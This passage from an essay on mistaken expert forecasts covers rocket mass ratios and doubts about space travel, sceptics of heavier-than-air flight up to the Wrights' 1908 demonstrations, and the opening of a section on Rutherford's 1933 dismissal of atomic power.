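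Real engines are less efficient. Goddard's best shots had turned about 64% of the powder's heat into motion. At that efficiency, nitroglycerine exhaust would leave at about 2.8 kilometres per second, and the ratio would rise to about 53. Goddard's 1919 figure, which allowed for gravity and air resistance, was 602. That is discouraging but finite, whereas Bickerton's argument implied that no amount of fuel would be enough.

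### Why rockets have stages

At a mass ratio of 24, everything except fuel makes up only about 4% of the starting mass. Perring, a deputy director of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, gave the starting weight of Germany's V-2 missile as 12.5 tons, somewhat more than two-thirds of it fuel, so its mass ratio was only a little over 3.

If engineers did much better than this and built rockets in which tanks and engines made up only a tenth of the weight, the mass ratio of a single rocket still could not exceed 10, even with no payload. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, such a rocket could never gain more than about 8.2 kilometres per second, however large it was. A critic who said that it could not escape from the Earth would be right.

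Designers can get round the limit by putting a smaller rocket on top of a larger one and dropping the larger one when it is empty. If three stages each add the same speed, each has to gain only about 3.8 kilometres per second. Each stage burns about 65% of the mass it starts with and drops another 7% as empty tanks and engine, leaving a little over 27%. After three stages, about one kilogram in every 49 launched reaches escape speed. Two stages would also work, but would need about 75 kilograms at launch for each kilogram that escaped.

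By 1938, sceptics could have read about staging in a newspaper. In *Just Moonshine*, a press report from that year, Professor A. D. Ross of the University of Western Australia described a 5,000-ton Moon ship with a 20-ton cabin, driven in turn by three charges of liquid hydrogen and oxygen weighing 4,000, 400 and 60 tons. Ross thought, fairly for the time, that rockets were good in theory but unpredictable in practice.

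In the same year, Orson Welles's radio play about an invasion from Mars alarmed some of its American listeners. Carter's *Rockets to the Moon* recounts that the news agency Science Service tried to calm them by arguing that, even in the weaker gravity of Mars, a rocket could not theoretically carry enough fuel to reach escape speed. Escape speed from Mars is about 5 kilometres per second, so the ideal nitroglycerine rocket would need a mass ratio of about 4. Such a rocket would be hard to build but is well within what theory allows.

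Carter also describes a better objection, from T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the science fiction magazine Amazing Stories but doubted that anyone would ever fly to other planets. Sloane thought that the acceleration needed to reach escape speed would crush the pilot. According to Carter, test flights and centrifuge experiments settled the question only in the late 1950s. A rocket can accelerate more gently, but then it needs more fuel.

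### Campbell's million tons

J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, showed how much more fuel a gentle ascent could take. In January 1941 he published "Rocket Flight to the Moon" in the Philosophical Magazine, a physics journal. He began with a newspaper's remark that a flight to the Moon seemed less remote than television had a hundred years earlier. He then calculated that a round trip would need a launch weight of a million tons for every pound of payload.

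Clarke, who found no fault with the mathematics, put the true figure at very roughly one ton per pound. He attributed the error to two of Campbell's assumptions, a flight path that wasted a great deal of energy and acceleration so slow that the rocket burned most of its fuel at low altitude, working against gravity. Clarke compared this to working out a car's performance with the brakes on.

The extra fuel needed for a slow climb is easy to estimate. A rocket hovering above its launch pad burns fuel and gains no speed. If its engine always pushes with twice the rocket's weight, half of the push holds the rocket up, and the engine has to supply twice the speed that the rocket gains. In the rocket equation, doubling the speed squares the mass ratio, so a ratio of 24 becomes about 580. This estimate is somewhat too high, because gravity weakens as the rocket climbs. With a push only a little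 greater than the weight, the ratio soon becomes absurdly large. Going too fast through the lower air also wastes fuel, because of air resistance. Goddard had explained, in the letter that Scientific American printed in 1921, that he chose the rocket's speed along its path to keep the starting mass to a minimum.

Campbell's mass was too large by a factor of about a million, but the errors behind it were much smaller. A million tons per pound is a ratio of about two billion to one, which corresponds to a total gain in speed of about 21 times the exhaust speed. A ton per pound corresponds to a little under 8 times, so cutting his required gain in speed to about a third would have corrected the mass. Because the mass rises exponentially with the required gain in speed, a forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about several things at once can easily arrive at a rocket that nobody could build.

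Some amateurs had already made a more realistic estimate. In January 1939 the British Interplanetary Society, an enthusiasts' club to which Clarke belonged, published a design for a six-stage, 1,000-ton ship. It would deliver one ton, including three astronauts, to the Moon and keep its last stage for the journey home. Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* calls the design "totally impractical" and says that its engines, a bundle of more than 2,000 solid-fuel rockets, would certainly not have worked. But the design's weight ratio of 1,000 to 1 was realistic. Apollo 11 weighed about 3,000 tons at launch and brought back a capsule of about 5 tons, a ratio of roughly 600 to 1.

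The paper's conclusion was milder than its arithmetic. A reader who believed Campbell's figure would not expect anyone ever to reach the Moon, but Campbell wrote that "it is always dangerous to make a negative prediction" and called the newspaper's comparison with television over-optimistic. That is an unusually clear claim about timing, because the newspaper had used a span of a hundred years. The first people landed on the Moon 28 years after the paper.

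### Nature's two reviews

Nature, the leading British scientific journal, had reviewed a book on space travel in 1924 by Hermann Oberth, the rocket theorist who had written to Goddard two years before. Oberth wanted to send people into space, and estimated that a rocket for two would weigh 400 tons and cost £50,000 at pre-war prices. The reviewer would not "venture to suggest" that the scheme might fail to come about before humanity was extinct. Clarke quotes the review in the introduction to a later edition of his 1962 book, excerpted in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025).

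Clarke mocks as timid the reviewer's suggestion that Oberth's plans might be realised before humans go extinct, since Oberth lived to see people on the Moon. The suggestion is almost useless as a prediction of timing, because extinction is a very distant deadline. But the reviewer was right to leave feasibility open when nobody had flown a liquid-fuel rocket. Clarke's own predictions, in a novel he wrote in 1947, were far more useful. He correctly predicted that the first rocket would hit the Moon in 1959, but his dates for people reaching orbit (1970) and landing on the Moon (1978) were too late.

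The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley reviewed *Rockets through Space*, by P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, in Nature on 14 March 1936, signing himself R. v. d. R. W. Clarke quotes only the passage in which Woolley dismisses space travel and rejects Cleator's analogy with the aeroplane, which people had also called impossible. Woolley wrote that the analogy "may be misleading, and we believe it to be so". Clarke also misquotes him as calling space travel "essentially impracticable", when Woolley's word was "unpractical", which is slightly weaker.

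The rest of Woolley's review, *Interplanetary Travel* (1936), is more careful. He starts from the same fact as Bickerton, that no chemical fuel has enough energy to lift its own mass out of the Earth's gravity. But he sees that a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and correctly concludes that the difficulty is the mass ratio. By his figures, a trip to Venus and back carrying 20 tons would need a rocket of 20 million tons. He adds that the travellers, wearing gas masks and equipped with ten tons of gear, would have to assemble a two-million-ton return rocket on the surface of Venus.

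These numbers don't fit together well. The ratio for the whole trip is a million to one, so if the two legs were about equally hard, the ratio for each would be about a thousand to one. The return rocket would then weigh 20,000 tons. Woolley's figure of two million tons would make leaving Venus far harder than leaving the Earth, although gravity on Venus is slightly weaker. Even 20,000 tons was enough to support the objection, and ninety years later nobody has been to Venus or any other planet.

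Woolley wrote that the position would "indeed be changed" if anyone learned to release "sub-atomic energy" safely, though a rocket would still have to carry something to throw out. He found no experimental support for Cleator's other hope, that electricity might cancel gravity. He also asked how a ship with no fuel to spare for braking would slow down at the end of its journey. The Moon has no air for a parachute, and he expected one to burn up on the return to Earth. Apollo carried fuel for the Moon landing, and for the return to Earth it used a heat shield and opened its parachutes late in the descent.

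Woolley qualified his final verdict on space travel with "under present conditions", so it was a claim about timing, though he gave no date. He told enthusiasts to go quietly about improving rockets, and he suggested a use for them. Air absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet light, so he proposed sending a spectrograph, an instrument that records the colours in light, to a height of a hundred miles. He thought this "possibly within their reach". In October 1946 American researchers used a captured V-2 to photograph part of the Sun's ultraviolet spectrum from high in the atmosphere. According to *Rocket Propulsion* (Gatland, 1947), V-2s were carrying instruments above a hundred miles almost every week by late 1947. Woolley's positive forecast came true in about ten years, but people who quote the review for its dismissal of space travel seldom mention this forecast.

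### "Utter bilge"

At the start of 1956 Woolley flew from Australia to London to become Astronomer Royal, Britain's most senior astronomical post, and reporters questioned him at the airport. According to Clarke, he answered, "Space travel is utter bilge." The first artificial satellite, Sputnik, was launched less than two years later, and people have associated the remark with Woolley ever since.

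According to *Utter Bilge?*, a Time report from that month, the reporters had asked about the prospects for interplanetary travel. Pharos (1956), a columnist in the Spectator, also describes Woolley as attacking "all this talk of interplanetary travel", and suggests giving him a medal for it. Watson, in *Reaching for the Stars*, quotes more of the answer. After "utter bilge", Woolley said he didn't think anybody would "ever put up enough money to do such a thing". He asked what good it would do, and said that spending the same money on first-class astronomical equipment would teach people much more about the universe.

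So Woolley was mainly claiming that space travel wasn't worthwhile, and predicting that nobody would pay for it. The astronomer Mike Dworetsky gives another version of the remark in a letter to a newspaper, *A touch of moonshine* (Dworetsky, 2004). In this version Woolley, answering questions about flying saucers and trips to the Moon, calls "all this writing about space travel" bilge and says that going to the Moon would cost "as much as a major war". Dworetsky adds that Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites. If so, Sputnik didn't refute him. When someone asked after the launch whether he stood by the remark, he replied, "It depends what you mean by utter bilge", according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Reasons for optimism*.

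Woolley judged the cost much more accurately than the enthusiasts did. In 1938, Ross estimated that the Moon ship would cost £20 million, or about $100 million. According to Time, engineers were quoting $4 billion in the years before Sputnik. Apollo cost about $25 billion, slightly less than the roughly $30 billion the United States had spent on the Korean War. Clarke later admitted that he and other campaigners for space flight had underestimated the cost. He wrote that they would have been "completely discouraged" if they had known in the 1930s that it would run to billions.

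Woolley was wrong that nobody would pay. Dworetsky says his only failure of vision was not foreseeing that a great power would spend so much for prestige in the Cold War, a subject on which an astronomer had no special knowledge. Woolley may well have been right that the money would have taught people more if it had gone to telescopes, though that is still open to argument.

His colleague J. G. Porter, another British astronomer, raised a more specific objection. Time reports that Porter called the general idea of space travel "sound enough" and expected that a satellite might soon be possible with existing fuels, but worried about steering. He calculated that an error of a thousandth of a mile per second in the initial speed might make a ship miss the Moon. On the way to Mars, he added, the delay in radio signals would make advice from home out of date. Porter went too far in thinking that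 a crew had no known way to find its speed and direction, but he had identified a problem that engineers did have to solve.

### The V-2 and the 3,000-mile missile

In 1943 British officials were trying to determine whether Germany was building a long-range rocket. Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe it was. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Cherwell thought that liquid fuel was unmanageable and that only solid fuel would work. He reasoned that a solid-fuel rocket with that range would have to be a "multi-stage monstrosity", with launch sites too big to hide. The same account attributes some of his resistance to jealousy of Duncan Sandys, the politician in charge of the investigation.

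Cherwell's conclusion followed reasonably well from his premise about fuel, but the premise was wrong. Goddard had flown a liquid-fuel rocket in 1926 and described the flight in print in 1936. By the time Cherwell made his case against the rocket, the Germans had gone much further and flown a long-range one in secret. Perring reports that their first V-2 exploded on the ground, the second rose a few feet and exploded, and the third blew up at about 15,000 feet. The fourth flew about 170 kilometres, and production began at the end of 1942.

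Sandys (1943), reporting on 26 August, reached a better answer despite some of the same confusion about fuel. He reasoned that a range of 200 miles was "by no means impossible" if the Germans had found a new fuel with a very high energy content. They had no such fuel, and the V-2 burned ordinary alcohol with liquid oxygen. But Sandys took seriously the statements of agents and prisoners, most of which gave ranges of over 100 miles, even though he did not know how the rocket worked.

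The first V-2 to hit London landed in Chiswick on the evening of 8 September 1944, according to Airplanes and Rockets. Cherwell's doubts had not left the government unprepared, as Churchill had listened to other advisers too. That November, Churchill reminded the House of Commons that he had warned it of rocket attacks in February (Hansard, 1944).

A critic who had said only that the V-2 was a waste of effort would have had a strong case. In a report published in The Gazette, the commander of Britain's air defences estimated that a V-2 took twenty times as much work to build as a V-1 flying bomb and delivered about the same amount of explosive. Germany could have built six or seven fighter aircraft with that effort. It launched more than 3,000 V-2s, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943). But the commander also found the V-2 more disturbing in some ways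 than the V-1, because it was hard to counter and would lead to further developments.

Cherwell returned to rockets in the House of Lords in May 1945. Clarke doesn't give the day, but it was probably during the debate on "directed missiles" on 30 May (Hansard, 1945). Cherwell worked out in his head that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel and could carry hardly any payload. This time his physics was right. A 3,000-mile shot needs a speed of about 5.8 kilometres per second, nearly three times that of a V-2's exhaust. The rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 18, so fuel would make up about 94% of the starting mass.

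Cherwell left his listeners to conclude that such a rocket would be useless. It would have been with ordinary explosive, since nobody would build a huge missile to deliver a ton or so to another continent. His fuel calculation still held, but within three months the atomic bomb had made it possible for a small payload to destroy a city. Clarke gives the bomb's weight as five tons and calculates that a rocket to carry it between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for a V-2.

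Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research and knew about the atomic bomb, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 1945. He was annoyed by writers who had been describing a 3,000-mile rocket that could carry an atomic bomb and land exactly on a target such as a city. He called this "impossible for many years" and said he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to do it. He concluded, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking", and wished the public would do the same.

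Bush's claim was about timing, despite the word "impossible", and "many years" makes it hard to score. On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union fired its R-7 missile about 6,000 kilometres, well over Bush's distance, though the dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The missile entered service around the end of 1959. Bush's prediction therefore held for 12 to 14 years, depending on how much weight one gives his condition that the weapon be precise. He was probably also right that nobody knew how to build such a weapon in 1945.

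Bush's advice to stop thinking about the missile is much harder to defend. A weapon that is 12 years away may take all 12 years to develop, so a country that waits until it looks close will start too late. Clarke says that the Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, and calls this the greatest failure of nerve in history. He doesn't show that Bush's testimony caused it, and his own account partly justifies the American delay, because thermonuclear bombs soon made warheads five times lighter and allowed much smaller missiles. The Soviet Union had designed the R-7 to carry an early thermonuclear warhead of about 5.5 tons. Later warheads were much lighter, which left the rocket larger than the military needed. The spare power made it a good space launcher, and on 4 October 1957 an R-7 put Sputnik into orbit.

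## Heavier-than-air flight, 1888 to 1908

Enthusiasts for space travel, including the author Woolley answered in 1936, liked to point out that scientists had once called the aeroplane impossible too. Several had, and the most careful of them argued from geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its wing area fourfold but its weight eightfold, because weight goes with volume, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, and Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of the day, both argued that a machine big enough to carry a person would be too heavy to fly.

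### The fifty-pound limit

Le Conte argued in Popular Science Monthly in 1888 that a true flying machine, one that could raise, support and propel itself, was physically impossible. Natural selection had been improving birds for ages, he wrote, but had never produced a flier much heavier than 50 pounds. He argued that engineers could not hope to match a bird's efficiency, so the weight limit for a machine was no higher. But a machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. The engineer alone would weigh 150 pounds, while a bird's "engineer", its brain, weighs perhaps an ounce. A Utah newspaper reprinted his conclusion as *A Flying Machine*.

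His figure for animals was reasonable at the time. The heaviest flying birds today, the bustards, reach about 40 pounds. But palaeontologists have since found extinct fliers that were much heavier, including Argentavis, a bird of perhaps 150 pounds, and Quetzalcoatlus, a flying reptile that probably weighed more than 400.

The weaker step was the claim that no machine could outdo an animal. In 1894 Octave Chanute, a retired engineer and leading authority on flying machines, estimated that a bird in ordinary flight has about 20 pounds of muscle for each horsepower. By then the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a steam engine that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower.

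Newcomb relied more on the geometry. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he predicted that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He repeated the argument in the magazine *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, and newspapers ran digests of it, such as *The Prospects for Flying*. This time he imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch case and able to carry a button. If every dimension were doubled, he argued, the wing area would be four times as large, so the machine and its load together could weigh only four times as much. The larger machine might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four.

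Newcomb asked how many times the inventor could enlarge the machine in this way before it failed to lift itself, but he didn't work out the answer. If the first machine weighed a quarter as much as the button it carried, then by his rule it could carry three buttons after one doubling and four after two, but after three it could not leave the ground.

Alexander Graham Bell had already pointed out that combining many small wings, instead of enlarging one, would get round this. Newcomb (1906), in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, admitted that this was "quite true" and said that the law applied only to machines built "on the same model throughout". He doubted that anyone could combine the forces of ten thousand tiny machines. But builders needed only to stack one wing above another, as Maxim had done and as Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, did in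 1903.

### What the argument leaves out

Newcomb's rule holds only if the larger machine flies no faster than the smaller one. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed through it, S is the wing's area, and C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine can support twice as much weight per square foot of wing by flying 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two).

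The Wrights' 1903 Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. Orville's telegram home gave its average speed through the air as 31 miles per hour. In pounds, square feet and miles per hour, ½ρ is about 0.00256 near sea level, so a lift coefficient of 0.6, which is moderate for a curved wing, gives

0.00256 × 31² × 510 × 0.6 ≈ 750 pounds

The Flyer weighed fifteen times Le Conte's limit. A one-eighth scale model would have a span of about 5 feet, weigh a pound and a half, and need to fly at 11 miles per hour. The full-sized machine was eight times as long and wide but needed to fly at only 31 miles per hour.

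Earlier in the same chapter of his 1906 book, Newcomb wrote that a plane at any given tilt can bear "any required weight" if it moves fast enough. He seems to have forgotten the effect of speed when he discussed the watch-case machine.

Newcomb's argument is much better when applied to power. If drag grows in proportion to weight, the enlarged machine needs about 11 times the power, because it has to move eight times the weight at 1.41 times the speed. Newcomb thought the enlarged engine would supply less than eight times the power. Someone who only enlarged a design would therefore eventually run out of power, which is probably one reason the heaviest birds struggle to take off. But engineers can also make engines lighter and wings more efficient.

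Chanute (1904) gives figures for two earlier full-sized machines, Maxim's of 1894 and one that the French electrical inventor Clément Ader built in 1897. The table shows the speed each machine would need with a lift coefficient of 0.6.

| Machine | Weight (pounds) | Wing area (square feet) | Speed needed (mph) | Horsepower | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 36 | 363 | 22 |
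| Ader, 1897 | 1,100 | 270 | 52 | 40 | 27 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 750 | 510 | 31 | 12 | 62 |

Maxim's machine ran along a track, and a second rail above the track held the machine down. According to Chanute, the air supported its whole weight at 36 miles per hour, as the equation predicts. In its last test, the machine tore up about 100 feet of the upper rail. So seven years before Newcomb called for "some new metal or some new force", a steam engine had lifted a machine ten times as heavy as the Flyer.

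William Beaty (1999), in a post to a physics mailing list, recalled an article that blamed most of Newcomb's error on his not foreseeing light petrol engines. The article also found, he said, that an efficient steam engine would have been enough once a few other mistakes were corrected. Maxim's test also suggests that steam could have been enough.

Chanute thought Maxim and Ader had failed because their machines were not stable. In 1894 he had called balance the most important unsolved problem, and the Wrights practised on gliders for three years before they fitted an engine. Newcomb, who wrote a great deal about lifting a machine, wrote little about keeping it level.

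### Landing, accidents and usefulness

Newcomb's other objections were more practical. He pictured the owner of an aeroplane "darting through the air at a speed of several hundred feet per second" and asked how the owner would stop. He argued that the machine would start to fall if it slowed down and would drop as "a dead mass" if it stopped.

This would have been a serious difficulty at about 200 miles per hour. Newcomb was thinking of a small, flat plane at a very slight tilt, which does need a high speed. The Flyer had large, curved wings and flew through the air at about 45 feet per second (31 miles per hour). On its first flight, on 17 December 1903, it flew into a strong wind and crossed the sand at only about 7 miles per hour.

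Newcomb considered tilting the wing upwards to land, but objected that this would increase the resistance. A pilot who is landing wants more resistance, to slow the machine. The steeper angle also raises the lift coefficient, up to a point, so the wing can carry the weight at a lower speed. Newcomb noticed that birds land safely, but thought they could do so only because their wings were so flexible.

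Newcomb also warned that if the engine failed, the machine would fall "like a wounded bird", whereas a steamship would float until help came. But an aeroplane without power can glide. Chanute reports that Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made more than 2,000 flights without an engine by 1896. Newcomb was right about the danger. Lilienthal died after a gust upset his glider, and the British engineer Percy Pilcher died three years later when a weak structure gave way.

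Newcomb wrote in 1901 that even with a new metal or force, a flying machine could not be expected to do more than carry its owner. He found it "hardly conceivable" that someone could fly from Boston to New York more quickly or cheaply than by train. Wilbur Wright carried a passenger, Charles Furnas, on 14 May 1908.

Chanute also underestimated the value of flying machines, although he knew the Wrights and believed in their machine. On 30 December 1903, thirteen days after they flew, he told a scientific meeting that flying machines would be useful in war, in sport and for reaching places such as cliffs, but were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He relied on the law of cubes and squares, as Le Conte and Newcomb had. He realised that higher speeds would reduce the wing area needed, but did not expect this to make much difference to the load.

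A fully loaded Boeing 747-400 has about 150 pounds on each square foot of wing, a hundred times as much as the Wright Flyer. With the same lift coefficient, it would have to fly ten times as fast as the Flyer, or about 310 miles per hour near sea level, which jet engines can easily achieve. Flaps raise the coefficient so that the plane can take off and land more slowly.

### How Newcomb's verdict hardened

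In his most quoted sentence, Newcomb wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. He thought this was proved as completely as any physical fact could be. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* traces the sentence to the 1906 book, published more than two years after the Wrights first flew, though writers often treat it as a forecast that the brothers refuted within weeks.

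Newcomb wrote in the preface that the chapter came mainly from The Independent and partly from his 1901 article. The chapter's 1906 wording is more pessimistic than the passages of the 1903 article that Today in Science History reproduces. In 1903 he called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than birds, but in the book he called this "not impossible". In 1903 he also compared flight to squaring the circle, then added that he did not claim this as a necessary conclusion from past experience. The book omits that sentence. It also changes "I do think" to "It is quite clear to me" where he says that success must await a different kind of progress.

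Even in 1906 he made his claim conditional on the knowledge of the day. He allowed that a flying machine might be possible with a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some unsuspected force, or with a way of reversing gravity. He was impressed by radium, discovered a few years before, and said that only "a bold prophet" would set limits to discovery. But the Flyer was made of spruce, ash, muslin and wire, with a petrol engine, so he had been wrong about what people could do with the materials they already had.

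The blunter claim that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible" is also attributed to Newcomb, but Today in Science History has found no original source for it.

### Kelvin and Melville

Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the time, is famous for saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. *Lord Kelvin citáty*, a Czech collection of quotations, prints a version dated 1895 but cites no letter, speech or article for it. Kelvin certainly did write a private letter of 8 December 1896 to Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, who had invited him to join the Aeronautical Society. Baden-Powell had become its honorary secretary that year, according to *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell*, and was trying to revive it.

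The letter, as Quotewise gives it, is friendly. Kelvin said that he had been "greatly interested in your work with kites", but had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and did not expect good results from any of the trials he had heard of. He was turning down an invitation and gave no calculation, so the letter is a private expression of disbelief, not an expert dismissal in the sense used here. He went further in an interview that the Newark Advocate printed in April 1902, predicting that "no balloon and no aeroplane will ever be practically successful". That is a public dismissal, though "practically" leaves some doubt about whether he was denying that flight was feasible or that it was worthwhile.

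In December 1901, Rear Admiral George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, wrote in the North American Review that "all confident prophecies at this time for future success" in flight were "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". People often quote the last phrase as if he had applied it to flying machines themselves. He was saying that nobody had good grounds for predicting flight, which is milder than saying that nobody would fly. He was still scathing, writing that "outside of the proven impossible" there was probably no better example than flight of speculation carrying people to the verge of the chimerical.

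Melville had some excuse in 1901. Maxim and Ader had spent about $100,000 each without achieving controlled flight, and Lilienthal and Pilcher were dead.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The Wrights themselves nearly gave up that summer. They had built the largest glider anyone had yet flown and calculated its lift from the published tables, but it produced only about a third of what they expected. It was also hard to control in turns. They went home in August thinking they had failed.

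In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur said that in 1901 he had told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. In Fred Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers, which Orville authorised, Wilbur says on the way home that it would not happen within a thousand years. Fifty is the more reliable figure because Wilbur gave it himself, only seven years after the event, though he too was relying on memory. He told the Aéro-Club that the mistake had made him distrust himself and avoid predictions ever since.

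The Wright brothers flew 28 months after that gloomy journey. In the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of some 200 wing shapes. They found that a constant engineers had used for more than a century to calculate air pressure was about 50% too high. The tables they had relied on were also wrong for a wing shaped like theirs. The lift equation worked once they had accurate numbers to put in it. Nobody in 1901 understood the problem better than Wilbur, but his estimate of the time until flight was about twenty times too long. He made it before the wind tunnel tests, when he had little basis for any date.

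### Langley and the million years

Samuel Langley was an astronomer like Newcomb but drew the opposite conclusion about flight. He was Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, which later funded Goddard. In 1896 he flew unmanned steam-driven models over the Potomac River near Washington. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley* describes one model making three circles and covering 3,200 feet. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person.

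The new machine was much like the models but about three and a half times as large, the kind of enlargement Newcomb had warned against. An exact copy at that scale would have 12 times the wing area and 43 times the weight. Langley could accept the extra weight because his machine had about twice the Flyer's wing area and more than four times its power. But Chanute, judging from newspaper photographs, thought that enlarging the models must have made the machine "very frail".

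Langley launched his machine by catapult from the roof of a houseboat, with his assistant Charles Manly on board. On 7 October 1903 it dropped straight into the river. On 8 December it broke up as it left the launcher, and Manly nearly drowned. Langley blamed the launching gear, as he had after failures with models in 1893. Chanute agreed that the gear seemed to be at fault and said the failures did not prove the machine worthless. According to the memoir on mechanical flight that Langley began and Manly completed, a similar French machine flew nearly 500 feet in 1907. This suggests the general layout could fly, but not that Langley's machine was strong enough or controllable.

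The New York Times printed an editorial, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", on 9 October 1903, two days after the first failure. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. On that basis, "mathematicians and mechanicians" might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years". The figure was a joke rather than a calculation. But the writer also mentioned a real difficulty, the relation between the weight and strength of materials, and ended by saying that people might employ the effort "more profitably".

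The Wrights flew 69 days later. In the meantime, the paper had responded to Langley's second failure by hoping that he would stop wasting "his time and money". This was defensible advice to Langley, who had spent the government's grant and had no machine that flew, but the paper was wrong to treat one failed design as evidence about every other.

### Why the doubts lasted until 1908

The brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the last 852 feet in 59 seconds. A newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, soon reported a flight of three miles, and other papers either copied the story or ignored it.

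The scientific press was slow to cover the flight. JF Ptak Science Books (2009) remarks on how little Popular Science Monthly reported about it in its 1903–04 volumes, although the magazine had given a page to Langley's failure. But in March 1904 it printed Chanute's paper, which says that the Wrights had tested their machine successfully and that "too much praise" was impossible. Chanute said that the brothers were "not yet ready" to reveal how they had built the machine or how they flew it.

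In May 1904 the Wrights invited reporters to a field outside Dayton, where the engine ran badly and the machine barely left the ground. Few reporters came back. Amos Root, a beekeeper, saw the later flights and described a complete circle in his magazine Gleanings in Bee Culture in January 1905. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in about 39 minutes, landing only when the fuel ran out.

Later that month the Wrights stopped flying and did not fly again until May 1908. They had no patent until May 1906 and feared that a rival who saw the machine would copy it, so they required governments to sign a contract before seeing it fly. The buyer would pay nothing until the machine had performed as promised. The offer was fair if the Wrights were telling the truth, but it could easily sound like a swindle to an official who had just seen a $50,000 project end with a crash in the Potomac.

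Scientific American expressed the doubts most clearly, in an article of 13 January 1906 about the Wrights' "fabled performances". Reports of the long flights had appeared in France, and the editors asked how such important experiments could have escaped American reporters, who they said would climb down a chimney if the door was locked. The editors were questioning the evidence, not claiming that flight was impossible. Their reasoning would have been good in most cases, because sensational events usually attract reporters, but they overestimated how hard the reporters had looked.

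The magazine then wrote to people the Wrights had named as witnesses, which few of the other doubters did. Eleven replied, and in April it published an account based on their answers. By December 1906 it was praising the brothers for the first successful aeroplane.

Many Europeans still doubted the Wrights after accepting that aeroplanes could fly. In February 1906 the Paris edition of the New York Herald wrote that the brothers were "either fliers or liars". That November the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres before a crowd in Paris, and in January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit. These public flights showed that heavier-than-air machines could fly, but they made it harder to believe that two Americans had flown much farther years earlier and then put their machine away.

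The doubts ended on 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew at a racecourse near Le Mans. He flew for less than two minutes, but he banked and turned with control that no French pilot could match, and French aviators who had doubted him publicly admitted they had been wrong. Orville began flying for the US Army in Virginia the next month. The Aeronautical Society, which Kelvin had declined to join twelve years before, awarded the brothers its gold medal, and *The Aeronautical Journal* (1909) printed Wilbur's reply, written at Le Mans on 3 December.

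## Atomic energy, 1933 to 1945

Ernest Rutherford was the leading authority on the atomic nucleus when he dismissed atomic power, whereas Simon Newcomb and Lord Kelvin had never built a flying machine when they dismissed the aeroplane. Rutherford had discovered the nucleus in 1911, and in 1919 he reported turning nitrogen into another element by firing alpha particles (helium nuclei) at it. On 11 September 1933 he reviewed 25 years of such work for the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester, and said that anyone who looked to it for a source of power was "talking moonshine".

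Reporters disagreed about how far Rutherford limited the remark. In the London Times version, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he says that a single reaction might give out much more energy than the proton supplied, but that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy "in this way". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote the New York Times version, in which he speaks only of what people can do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Nature's reporter, who signed as A. F., reduced the warning in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) to one sentence, in which such hopes are "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933) reported that experiments had "proved" the hopes to be moonshine. It also said that the atom had "at least 80 constituents", probably a misreporting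 of a reference by Rutherford to the eighty-odd chemical elements.

A. S. Eve's 1939 biography has the strongest wording, in which Rutherford believes that nobody is "likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale. This is close to claiming that atomic power would never be feasible. But the London and New York papers of 12 September both limit his remark to the methods of 1933, so he probably stated a limit at Leicester.

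Rutherford had met scepticism himself. According to Nature's reporter, Kelvin read Rutherford's book on radioactivity in the 1900s and "remained unconvinced" that elements could change.

### The arithmetic behind the remark

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. When a lithium nucleus absorbed a proton, it split into two alpha particles and released about 17 million electron volts of energy (one electron volt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt). One British newspaper looked forward to "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour".

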